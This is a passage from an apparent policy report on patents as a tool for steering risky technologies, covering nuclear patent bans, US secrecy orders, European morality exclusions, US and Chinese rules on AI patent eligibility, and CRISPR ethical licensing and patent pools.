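An invention that also has other uses can still get a patent, but the owner has no rights over its use in atomic weapons, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The owner of a patent on a fast electrical switch, for example, could sue a company that copied it for medical equipment but not one that copied it for warheads. If anything, this makes warheads easier to build, because the builder needs no licence.

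The patent ban probably deterred almost nobody. The government was the only lawful American customer for an atomic bomb and paid for the research directly, so weapons designers did not need a patent to earn a living. The law also has a section on compensation, awards and royalties, listed in the U.S. Code's *Patents and Inventions*, so an inventor could still hope for some reward. Private companies stayed out of weapons because the government owned the material, licensed the plants and kept the designs secret. These controls had the advantages Sandberg found in successful bans, since a bomb needs rare materials and large, visible factories.

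A government that refuses patents also loses an easy way to learn about inventions, because inventors no longer have a reason to file. Congress dealt with this by requiring people to report inventions useful in atomic energy unless a patent application already described them. A government that refused patents on dangerous AI methods would probably need a similar rule.

### How a secrecy order works

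Unlike a refusal, a secrecy order stops other people from learning about the invention. Patent offices normally publish the applications they receive, and Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can keep an application secret even if it comes from a private inventor who used no public money.

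About 25 examiners screen roughly 600,000 applications a year and spend about two minutes on each, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Two minutes may be enough to recognise a torpedo, but an examiner could easily miss that a general method of training AI models also makes biological weapons easier to design.

Examiners refer sensitive applications to defence agencies. According to the USPTO, if the head of an agency determines that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, and the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent while the order lasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the mildest orders forbid exports but allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes. The strictest treat the application as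 classified, requiring secure storage and forbidding disclosure. Orders last one year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely. Inventors can appeal an order, but they risk up to two years in prison if they break it.

Inventors under secrecy orders can ask for compensation, but *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes this right as theoretical. Most orders apply to government staff or contractors, who can expect them. Private inventors may have no warning that their work could count as a threat. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the US Air Force over a secrecy order in 2014 and settled the following year for $63,000.

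The table gives the latest counts by fiscal year. The figures up to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office statistics. The 2025 figures come from two less authoritative sources, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and a video about secrecy orders, *Your patent sucks*, but their total is consistent with the official 2024 count.

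| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | Orders in effect at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

Nobody outside the government knows how many of these orders cover AI, or whether any do. The published statistics do not list the technologies covered, and the government has not released its current criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Navy and Air Force asked for 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, which suggests military hardware but does not rule out software. An older list shows that in 1971 the agencies were considering restrictions on technologies well beyond weapons, including computer-aided design and solar generators.

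In 2012 the patent office also asked for comments on using secrecy orders to withhold patents whose publication would harm American "economic security". Companies and lawyers' groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system. Such a rule could have covered much commercial AI.

### Wartime orders and the firms that received them

The best evidence about the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them, or about one for every 25 applications. They covered fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies what happened to the inventions and the firms that made them.

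Simply comparing secret patents with other patents would be misleading, because officials tried to pick out the most important inventions. After the war, secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross instead relied on the government having lifted most of the remaining orders on the same day, 30 November 1945, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. He measured the citation gap between secret patents and others in the same field and year, and checked whether it changed with the filing date.

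For firms without government research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on invention. These firms' secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to other patents from the same periods. Most of the difference came from inventions that other people filed three or four years after the original, and it then faded. Gross therefore thinks the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the originals permanently.

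He found no such effect on government contractors' inventions. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may be why later work on their inventions continued.

The orders also changed what firms worked on. Compared with its prewar record, a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none ordered secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms reacted much more strongly than large firms, which showed no significant change.

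Gross cannot be sure whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. He suspects they did less research, because large firms would have reacted more if firms had only switched to trade secrets. He also notes the most heavily affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war, so total invention in them may not have suffered much.

This is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that withholding patents can push firms out of a field. But military contractors stayed, and the firms that left were mainly those without a government customer. Those are the wrong firms to push out if a technology's main danger is its use in war.

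Secrecy orders could also keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. Buyers may have lost less than this suggests, because other companies could have sold substitutes.

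The orders seem to have kept the inventions largely out of print, though wartime censorship and other security measures probably helped. Gross compared new technical words from the titles of secret patents with new words from other patents. Until 1945, neither group became more common than the other in books or in the text of other patents. Then the use of words from secret patents jumped. Foreign governments could still have learned about the inventions in other ways. Soviet spies, for example, got information about the bomb from inside the Manhattan Project, whose patents Gross leaves out.

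### Follow-on invention in peacetime

Gross's results might not apply in peacetime, because war changed so much else. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied American patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. They had to work around the fact that nobody can cite a patent while it is secret.

They instead counted citations to the earlier patents that the secret inventions built on. Suppose one inventor patents a new antenna, and another improves it but receives a secrecy order. Other people can still cite the original patent. If they would have learned from the secret improvement, research in that line should slow down, and the original should receive fewer citations. The researchers compared 505 such originals with 1,244 other patents from the same fields and years that had received the same number of citations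 before the secrecy order.

While the order lasted, the originals behind secret inventions received about 1.4 fewer citations each than the comparison patents, a shortfall of 41 percent of the sample average. Over the period up to five years after the secret patent came out, the shortfall was 45 percent, so the lost work did not reappear once the order ended. In a statistical model better suited to counts, the shortfalls were 29 and 33 percent. Orders that lasted less than a year had no effect, as expected, because the office did not publish ordinary applications in their first year either.

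Some of the missing inventions may exist in secret, because people working on sensitive technology might receive secrecy orders themselves or decide not to file for patents. If this were the main explanation, citations from military contractors should have fallen most. They fell by about 27 percent of their average, while citations from everyone else fell by about 72 percent. This makes a real loss of invention more likely. But the study measures the combined effect of hiding the invention and delaying the patent, so it cannot isolate the effect of publication.

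### Keeping inventions from defenders

Secrecy stops people from building protections as well as dangerous technologies, which makes a fall of around 40 percent in follow-on work less clearly welcome. Cryptography, for example, protects messages and bank transfers as well as military plans. The patent office ordered 45 percent of cryptography applications secret between 1939 and 1945, and 71 percent in the peak year. Only nuclear reactions had a higher rate. Two cryptographic inventions from that period stayed secret until 2000.

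Secrecy helps only as long as attackers do not find the same thing themselves. Suppose an inventor discovers a new way to break into computer systems, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that a hostile group discovers it independently. The chance that the group has it is about 59 percent after four years and 89 percent after ten. Meanwhile, anyone who has not heard of the method cannot defend against it.

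The orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied lasted 4.1 years on average, but their sample includes only orders that the government eventually lifted. It lifted 111 orders in the six years to 2025, while about 6,000 were in effect. Many inventions must therefore stay secret for decades. One reason may be that officials have little to gain from lifting an order. During the war, a single agency could have an invention made secret, but all four reviewing agencies had to agree to release it, and one official wrote of a "natural tendency" to "play it safe".

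The government can allow an invention under a secrecy order to be disclosed to people it trusts, including those who need to defend against it. This works well when the defenders are a few military suppliers, but it would work badly for a method of attacking AI systems, because every company that runs such a system could need to know about it. AI developers can also avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents, and they lose little by doing so if they sell access to a model and keep its methods as trade secrets.

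### Europe's exclusion of immoral inventions

Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, the treaty that governs the European Patent Office, bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or "ordre public" (roughly, public order). A ban on the invention in some country is not enough by itself. A 1998 EU directive adds specific exclusions for biotechnology, including the use of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes.

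The best-known case involved Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist who had patented a way of making nerve cells from human embryonic stem cells in the hope of treating diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011) the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an invention is unpatentable if it requires the destruction of human embryos, even if somebody else destroyed them long before and the patent does not mention it. The court also ruled that the exclusion covers scientific research.

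The ruling did not forbid that research; the judges noted that the directive covers only patents and does not regulate the use of embryos in science. Brüstle and his competitors could continue their work wherever national law allowed it, and the competitors no longer risked infringing the excluded part of his patent. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let him keep a narrower version of the patent, for cells obtained without destroying embryos.

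Stem cell researchers had warned that the loss of patents would drive investment out of Europe, but nobody seems to have measured convincingly whether it did. The effect would be hard to isolate because the science was also changing. By 2007, four years before the ruling, researchers could turn ordinary adult human cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. This gave companies a less controversial alternative, so a later fall in embryonic research would not prove that patent law caused it.

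There are also reasons to expect a modest effect. A company refused a patent in Europe may still get one in the United States. If Europe accounts for a quarter of its expected profits, the refusal puts only that quarter at risk. Even there, an approved treatment would get the data protection that EU law gives new medicines. The ruling may have mattered more to a small European firm whose main asset was its patent.

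Moral exclusions are also a poor fit for dual-use technology. The European Patent Office's examination guidelines discuss a method of breaking open locked safes, which could be used by a burglar for theft or by a locksmith in an emergency. Examiners raise no moral objection because the method has a legitimate use. By the same reasoning, they would probably accept an AI tool that finds flaws in software. China also applies an ethics test to AI patents, but any such test has to deal with dual-use inventions. If examiners allow every invention with a legitimate use, they will refuse very little, and if they are stricter, they will also refuse patents on tools that defenders need.

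## Patent eligibility for AI in the United States and China

Since January 2026, Chinese examiners have had explicit instructions to refuse patents on AI systems whose data or decisions break the law or offend social morality. American examiners apply no such test to AI. They ask whether an invention improves technology, and since late 2025 the US patent office has made it easier for AI developers to show that theirs does.

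### Ordinary machine learning in a new field

The main American court ruling on AI patents is Recentive v. Fox, which the Federal Circuit decided in April 2025. Recentive Analytics owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes television stations show in which cities. In the scheduling method, the user enters details such as ticket prices and venue availability. A model learns from past events how such details affect attendance or profit, proposes a schedule, and revises it when conditions change. Recentive did not invent a new kind of model. Its patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique", according to the court's opinion, which is attached to Recentive's appeal to the Supreme Court (Guy, Stavinoha and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025).

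The judges applied the two-step Alice test and held that nobody can patent the use of established machine learning methods on a new kind of data. Recentive argued that its model was trained repeatedly and adjusted to new information, but the judges replied that all machine learning works this way. Being new to event planning and faster than a human planner did not make the method eligible. The judges also objected that the patents didn't explain how they achieved any improvement to machine learning, so the public would have learned little in exchange for the monopoly. They limited the ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning without improving the models, and said machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology".

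Inventors who do improve the models could face a different objection, that they are trying to patent mathematics. Crouch (2025), in *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas*, quotes Recentive's lawyer telling the judges that his client would have faced this objection if it had claimed a better algorithm. The court left that question open.

### A method for learning without forgetting

The patent office took up the question five months later in Ex parte Desjardins. Google had applied in 2019 to patent a remedy for "catastrophic forgetting", which happens when a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The method estimates how important each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) is to the old task, and then holds back changes to the important ones. In a simple version, training on the new task would minimise

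E + λ · Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where E is the model's error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, wᵢ is its importance to that task, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. If λ is 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 1 when its importance is 100, but only 0.01 when its importance is 1. The model therefore learns the new task mostly by changing parameters that the old task didn't need.

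Officials might understandably call this mathematics. According to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins*, an examiner rejected the application as obvious, and Google appealed to the patent office's internal board. In March 2025 the board agreed with the examiner and added its own objection that the method was an abstract algorithm. In July it refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive*.

The Senate confirmed John Squires as director of the office on 18 September, and eight days later he overturned the board's eligibility ruling. He agreed that the application involved a mathematical concept, but found that the invention improved how the model itself works by reducing storage and simplifying the system. He warned that excluding AI inventions as a category "jeopardizes America's leadership in this critical emerging technology". He left the obviousness rejection in place, so the decision did not give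 Google a patent.

The office made the decision binding on its examiners and board in November. Its notice, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025), presents the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate description as the proper tools for limiting what patents cover. In December the office changed the examiners' manual to match. Under the new text, set out in Kim (2025), *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, an examiner asks whether the application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to recognise an improvement in technology. The examiner then checks that the claims, which define what the patent covers, include the parts that produce the improvement. Examiners may not dismiss those parts as "generic computer components" without considering whether they solve a technical problem.

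Kim's memo describes the changes as consistent with existing practice, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) describes them as a significant shift. On 30 December, the board accepted a system of interchangeable machine learning models in Ex parte Carmody, with reasoning similar to that in Desjardins. In April 2026, the office also updated its advice on submitting expert declarations that an invention is a technical advance. According to Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, the office reports that applicants who submit these declarations are having success.

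### The patent office and the courts disagree

The Federal Circuit has stayed strict on AI patents. In February 2026 it rejected a machine learning patent that a technology company had asserted against Amazon, as Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reports. In July it rejected two patents in Dental Monitoring v. Align, a dispute over software that judges from a photograph whether a patient's dental aligner fits. Some of the claims required training the model on more than a thousand images of teeth. The court said that training a model on a particular set of data is part of machine learning, not an improvement to it. It also noted that the patents let users pick the model from a list of well-known ones. Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) points out that the nonprecedential decision leaves room for patents on deep learning inventions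 that contain a specific technical improvement.

Mayer Brown (2025) argues that the court and the patent office approach eligibility in much the same way, despite the different outcomes. Recentive admitted that it had not improved machine learning, while Google described a specific way of doing so. This difference explains the two main cases well, but an inventor whose improvement is less clear still faces a risk. The director of the patent office can instruct examiners but not judges, so a company may get a patent from the office and lose it when it sues a competitor.

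The Supreme Court could settle the matter but has repeatedly declined to. It refused Recentive's petition in December 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al*, 2025). In May 2026 it turned away another challenge to how lower courts apply Alice (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Rideshare Company's Bid to Revive Patents*, 2026), and on 16 November it refused two more petitions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026). These refusals set no precedent, but they leave the Federal Circuit's approach in force.

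Small inventors may be poorly served when the patent office grants patents readily but courts often invalidate them. A patent that would probably fail in court is still useful to a patent assertion entity that collects payments by sending demand letters, or to a large company that wants a big portfolio for countersuits. It is much less useful to a startup that needs to stop a specific competitor from copying its product.

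### Why the American test ignores danger

Neither the court nor the office considers what harm an AI invention could do. The examiners' manual lists a virus scanner and a method of spotting suspicious network activity among the eligible inventions, and an email filter among the ineligible ones. The filter's owner argued that it shrank a "protection gap", but the patent claims left out the features meant to do this. All three inventions protect people, and the decisions depended on how the owners had described them.

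The test may even favour work on AI capabilities slightly over work on safety. Federal Circuit judges routinely reject patents that cover "collecting information, analyzing it, and displaying certain results". Many tools for monitoring AI fit that description, because they collect what an AI system writes or does, analyse it for signs of misconduct and alert a person. A company that trained a standard classifier on records of AI agents misbehaving would have much the same problem as Recentive, because it would be applying a known method to new data. A technique that lets a model learn more tasks with less storage has a better chance, because it changes the model itself. Safety inventors can reduce this disadvantage by claiming a specific technical mechanism, as the inventors of the network monitor did.

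Even if the patent office wanted to favour safety, Google's method would be hard to classify. A developer could use it to preserve a model's safety training while teaching it something new, or to build a model with more skills, some of them dangerous.

The slight disadvantage for monitoring tools probably matters little. Software companies did not abandon research when Alice weakened their patents, and every AI company may copy a monitor that has no patent. Guy and colleagues argue that the harm is greater. They cite a survey in which 39 percent of investors said that fewer software patents would make them less willing to invest, and their examples of machine learning inventions under threat include a smartwatch that detects seizures. But they were writing on behalf of a company that had just lost its patents, and survey answers are weaker evidence than what investors did after Alice. Guy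 and colleagues' warning about secrecy is more convincing. IBM has said that uncertainty over eligibility would make it rely more on trade secrets and copyright, and small companies did move towards secrecy after Alice.

### China's ethics rule for algorithms

Article 5 of China's Patent Law has long barred patents on inventions that break the law, violate social morality or harm the public interest. *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* (Xu, 2026) explains that examiners used to apply the illegality ground mainly to products that were criminal in themselves or led directly to crime, such as gambling machines and equipment for making counterfeit money. They applied the morality ground to human cloning and research on human embryos.

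China's patent office extended this to the inner workings of AI with section 6.1.1 of its examination guidelines, in force since 1 January 2026. Examiners must refuse an application involving an algorithm or business method if its data collection, labelling, rules or recommendations contain anything illegal, immoral or harmful to the public interest. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* translates the guidelines' two worked examples.

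One patent application covers a mattress display for shopping malls. A camera in the display photographs customers, and software identifies them by their facial features. A central server works out which mattresses each person prefers so that the shop can target its marketing. Chinese privacy law allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public safety requires them and signs warn people about them. Using the images for any other purpose requires each person's separate consent. Selling mattresses is not a matter of public safety, and nothing in the application shows that customers know about the camera or have agreed to it. The examiner should refuse the patent because the invention breaks the law.

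The other example is a model that chooses a self-driving car's path, and therefore whom it hits, when the car cannot avoid hitting someone. Its training data include the speeds and positions of vehicles and obstacles, the age and sex of pedestrians, and the paths that vehicles took in past emergencies. Here the guidelines rely on social morality instead of a specific law. According to them, all lives have equal value, and choosing victims by age and sex would reinforce prejudice and undermine public trust in the technology.

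Both inventions might also be rejected in the United States, but for a different reason. As described, they apply ordinary machine learning to customers' faces or traffic accidents, which is what Recentive did with event schedules. If the mattress company had developed a better way to train face recognition models, an American examiner could accept that method, and the hidden camera would not count against it.

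China has concerns about ethics, but *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026*, a summary by the European Patent Office, describes the revision as part of a strategy to strengthen protection for new technologies. Chinese examiners can still reject routine uses of machine learning for lack of inventiveness. In another example from the guidelines, an applicant claims a method of counting ships in photographs, but an earlier document describes the same method for counting fruit on trees. The method is not inventive because the applicant has changed the object but not the training. The reasoning is close to that in Recentive, but the examiner compares the method with an earlier one and does not have to decide whether it is an abstract idea.

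### Whether losing the patent would stop the product

Refusing the patent would probably not keep the mattress display out of shops. A retailer that spent $1 million on the system and made an extra $500,000 a year from its own mattress sales would recover its money in two years, whether or not competitors could copy the system. Privacy law is a much stronger deterrent because it can punish the retailer for using the camera. Refusing the patent adds little if officials enforce that law, and it lets every other shop install the same system without a licence if they don't. The refusal would matter more to a specialist firm that wanted to sell such displays to many shops, since its competitors could copy its product.

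A carmaker would have even less reason to care about being denied a patent on a model that chooses between pedestrians. It earns money from the whole car, and buyers don't choose a car for that feature. It can also hide the model in the car's software and treat it as a trade secret. Safety regulators and the threat of lawsuits give it stronger reasons to avoid such a model. A published patent would at least have let regulators and the public see what the company had designed.

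Applicants can often satisfy the rule by changing what they write in the application. Xu, a Chinese patent attorney, advises them to describe how users give consent, where the data come from and how the system removes personal details. This may lead some engineers to think about consent earlier. But patent examiners do not inspect the product, so a company could describe a consent screen in its application and leave it out of the product.

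The driving example also shows the limits of judging AI by a written description. The fault is easy to see because the applicant lists age and sex among the model's inputs. Another developer could train a model on camera images without those labels, and the model might still learn to treat children and old people differently. The application would look harmless, and the developer might not know of the problem. Many dangerous capabilities similarly come from training on large amounts of data, and nobody writes them down as features.

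Both official examples concern the treatment of individuals, as does most of Xu's advice. In Xu's view, software that labels people as suspects because of their skin tone is unethical, but software that does so by analysing their facial muscle movements is acceptable. This is one lawyer's reading, not official policy, but it suggests that a powerful surveillance tool could pass. The phrase "public interest" is broad enough to cover AI that helps people make weapons or break into computer systems. If examiners applied it to such AI, they would face the dual-use problem that European examiners avoid by accepting inventions with a legitimate use.

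The strongest argument for the Chinese rule may be that companies learn from a patent refusal what the government disapproves of. A firm that depends on official goodwill might drop a product for that reason, even if the patent would have been worth little.

### Inventions without a human inventor

Patents may become a weaker tool for steering AI in either country because both recognise only human inventors. The current American guidance dates from 28 November 2025. WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025) explains that examiners now apply the same test to inventions made with AI as to any others, which is whether a person conceived the invention. Conception means having a definite idea of the complete, working invention, so setting the problem is not enough. The new guidance replaced a February 2024 version that applied the test for joint inventors, under which each person must contribute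 significantly to the invention.

Suppose an engineer thinks of a new way to detect intruders on a network and asks an AI system to write and test the code. She conceived the invention and can patent it. If she only asks the system to find a better way to detect intruders, and it returns a complete method she had not thought of, she probably did not conceive it. If nobody else did either, the method has no inventor and cannot be validly patented.

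China's 2026 guidelines specify that an inventor must be a natural person, not an AI system, and require applicants to provide identity information for every inventor. But examiners generally do not check whether the people named made a creative contribution, unless they see evidence to the contrary. A company could therefore list an employee as the inventor of something its AI system devised. American examiners also depend heavily on what applicants tell them, though a competitor accused of infringement has good reason to investigate who had the idea.

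If companies honestly follow the rules requiring a human inventor, stronger patents for safety technology would reward a shrinking share of safety research as AI does more of the inventing. Refusing patents on dangerous technology would matter less too, because much of it would not qualify anyway. The rules also give companies a reason to keep AI-made inventions secret, since publishing them would not earn a patent.

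AI may also reduce the need for patents by making invention cheaper. In the earlier example, a project that cost $60 million and would earn $10 million a year needed a little over nine years of exclusivity to break even. If AI reduced the cost to $6 million, the company would need between seven and eight months, which it might get from a head start alone. But competitors can also use AI to copy products faster, which shortens the head start. And some costs, such as those of clinical trials, come mainly from testing inventions, so they may fall much less than the cost of coming up with them.

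## Owners who attach conditions: gene editing and AI

In the cases so far, governments made the rules, but a patent owner can also steer a technology by deciding who may use it and for what. The best-known examples involve CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA.

### Gene-editing licences that forbid certain uses

The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, owns some of the most important CRISPR patents. In September 2016 it announced that it had licensed them to the seed company Monsanto. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) explains that Monsanto may use CRISPR to develop drought-resistant crops, for example, but not for gene drives, sterile seeds or commercial tobacco products. A gene drive makes an engineered gene pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring, so the gene can spread through a whole wild population.

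Issi Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, gives the reasons for the bans in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Gene drives could disrupt ecosystems, sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year, and better tobacco plants might lead people to smoke more. A company may still edit naturally sterile plants or use tobacco plants to make proteins for medicines.

The Broad had already put conditions on an exclusive licence it gave Editas Medicine in 2014 for treating human disease. Editas agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose, and not to edit animal cells to grow organs for transplant into people.

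Nobody seems to have measured whether these clauses changed what companies did. The ban on sterile seeds probably changed little, because no company had sold such seeds in the three decades since they were first proposed. The tobacco clause is more likely to have mattered, because the tobacco industry might pay for modified plants.

Guerrini and colleagues still see several advantages over waiting for a law. A single owner can act without getting many other people to agree, and courts can enforce a licence, which they can't do with most professional guidelines. The restrictions also end when the patents do, which gives lawmakers time to work out something permanent. The earliest of the main CRISPR patents will expire in 2033, according to Sherkow's *A Bare Hope of a Result* (2025).

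A licence binds only the people who sign it, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The Broad's conditions on its commercial licensees did not stop him, and a Chinese criminal court later sent him to prison. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor who has proposed using patent licences to curb the editing of human embryos, accepts that enforcement stops at the border. In BioNews' *Human germline genome editing could be curbed by patent law*, he says no international agency will stop people from travelling abroad for such procedures.

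The Broad is also not the only owner of CRISPR patents, and it has fought the University of California and its partners over them since both sides filed applications in 2012. Broad Institute's *Statements and background on the CRISPR patent process* warns that a company may need a licence from each side. Where a company needs both sets of patents, split ownership can make a restriction stronger, because either owner can refuse permission. If either owner's patents are enough, the company can go to whichever has the looser terms. If a court cancels a patent, the conditions attached to it end too.

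### Private owners and public rules

The Broad's decision about gene drives also affects people outside agriculture. Rozen acknowledges that a gene drive might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. The agricultural licences do not cover all malaria research, and the Broad lets academic and non-profit researchers use its tools freely. Even so, a private institute weighed a possible benefit to some people against a risk to ecosystems that belong to everyone, and neither the institute nor the outside experts it consulted were elected.

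Guerrini and colleagues recognise that owners may not want this responsibility, and that different owners could adopt contradictory rules. Restrictions also reduce what a licensee will pay, so an institution that needs the money has a reason to leave them out. Guerrini and colleagues recommend that owners publish and explain their restrictions, as the Broad did, and they want licences to complement public regulation, not replace it. Publishing a bad rule exposes it to public criticism but gives no one the power to overturn it.

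This objection is weaker when the owner enforces something that most people already accept. The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* bases restrictions on "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus", and in 2016 there was wide agreement that doctors should not yet use edited embryos to start pregnancies. The objection is stronger when people disagree about the technology, as they do about much of AI. For example, an AI company would be taking a side in an ongoing political argument whether it refused to license its patents for military use or licensed them to everybody.

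### Using patents to open a field or close it

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped invent CRISPR gene drives, wanted to use patents to change how other scientists work. He had developed the idea for the drives mostly on paper in 2014. A few months later, a laboratory in California came up with it independently and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with safety controls he thought inadequate. A single escaped fly might have spread the gene across the country.

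MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) describes Esvelt's plan to make university scientists disclose their proposed gene drive experiments before starting them and follow agreed safety procedures. If they refused, he would try to enforce the patents against them. American academics mostly ignore patents because owners traditionally leave basic researchers alone, but the law does not require owners to do so. Sherkow thought the plan could work legally, although Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence.

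Esvelt could not do this alone. Harvard had filed the gene drive patent application on which he was a co-inventor, and he was still talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about their broader CRISPR patents. There is little sign that the plan changed the field. In Esvelt (2018), an article for infectious disease doctors and researchers, he was still arguing that scientists ought to choose openness. The threat may have been hard to make credible, because a university that sues other universities' scientists can expect its own scientists to be sued in return.

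In December 1997, Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for a patent on a technology they wanted to stop altogether: mixing human embryo cells with those of a monkey, ape or other animal to create a creature that was part human. Weiss (1998), in *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent*, reports that Newman had never made such a creature and never intended to. An applicant can patent an invention without building it if the description is detailed enough. Newman wanted to keep others from using the method, and to make the patent office and the courts reconsider patents on living things.

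Bruce Lehman, the head of the patent office, responded within hours of reading the application. *Gods and Monsters* (Dowie, 2004) reports that he announced the office would never approve it or patent any other "immoral inventions", although American patent law, unlike European law, gives the office no power to refuse an invention on moral grounds. The office formally rejected the application in June 1999, partly for a different reason, that its claims were broad enough to cover a human being (BioCentury, *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit*, 1999).

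Newman and Rifkin kept trying to get the patent until 2005, but the office never granted it. While the application was pending, Rifkin used it as a threat. Kamenetsky reports in *Chimera conflict* that when scientists discussed making embryos that were part human and part mouse, Rifkin warned them that they would infringe the patent if the office granted it.

BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* calls the final rejection a victory of sorts, because it set a precedent that could keep others from profiting from similar creatures. Without a patent, though, Newman and Rifkin could not sue people who used the method. They could only hope that nobody else would get a patent either, and scientists with private money remained free to do the research. The decision also left open how human a creature has to be before it becomes unpatentable. The patent office had already granted patents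 on mice with human immune cells.

### Patent pools with conditions for joining

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together on common terms. Eight large owners of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, ran one so that manufacturers could get a single licence instead of negotiating with each owner. Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers could also use a pool to spread ethical standards. Members would share their patents, and only developers who followed the pool's standards could join or use the patents. The pool might, for example, refuse licences to companies that make autonomous weapons.

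Such a pool works only if staying out is expensive. A developer should join if

q · D > K

where K is what the standards would cost it each year, q is the chance that the pool sues it and wins, and D is the yearly cost of losing. If the standards cost $50 million and losing would cost $200 million, the developer should join only if it thinks the chance is above one in four. The standards that matter most for safety may be the most expensive, so they need the most credible threat.

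So far the threat has not been very credible. In 2020 Calvin and Leung knew of no large-scale patent litigation over broad machine learning methods, though they mention disputes over stolen trade secrets, such as Waymo's with Uber over self-driving cars. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind said they held their patents defensively, while Facebook would not say how it planned to use its own. Later American cases such as Recentive v. Fox and Dental Monitoring v. Align concerned particular applications of machine learning, not the basic methods for training large models.

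Microsoft held the most American machine learning patents in the counts that Calvin and Leung reproduce. Those counts stop in 2015, the year OpenAI's founders announced it and six years before Anthropic existed, so they are a poor guide to who could run a pool now. OpenAI seems to have filed few patents in its early years, but it began receiving American ones in 2024. Google has a 2019 American patent on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and its rivals openly went on building transformers. If Google had wanted to impose conditions on the whole industry, that patent might have been the obvious one to start with, but Google would have risked countersuits over products ranging from its search engine to its phones.

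A pool could reduce that risk for its members. Google and other companies already belong to one, the Open Invention Network, which protects developers who use the Linux operating system from patent suits. Its members agree not to sue one another over Linux patents, an arrangement they mostly want anyway, whereas a safety pool would require members to give up profitable products or spend more on testing.

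Competition law limits what a pool can demand. A company acting alone can usually refuse to license a patent, but competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a rival may look like a cartel. Calvin and Leung therefore advise caution. A narrow condition that applies equally to everyone, such as a ban on use in autonomous weapons, should be easier to defend than a vague requirement to behave responsibly, which the largest members could use to keep out a cheaper competitor. Broad safety standards, however, are harder to write as narrow conditions.

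Developers can also resist conditions. Facebook once tried to add a term to the licence for React, its free software for building websites. Users who sued Facebook over patents would have lost their licence. Facebook dropped the plan after developers objected. Although React is useful, its users evidently had enough alternatives, or enough influence, to refuse the term.

### Copyleft with an enforcer

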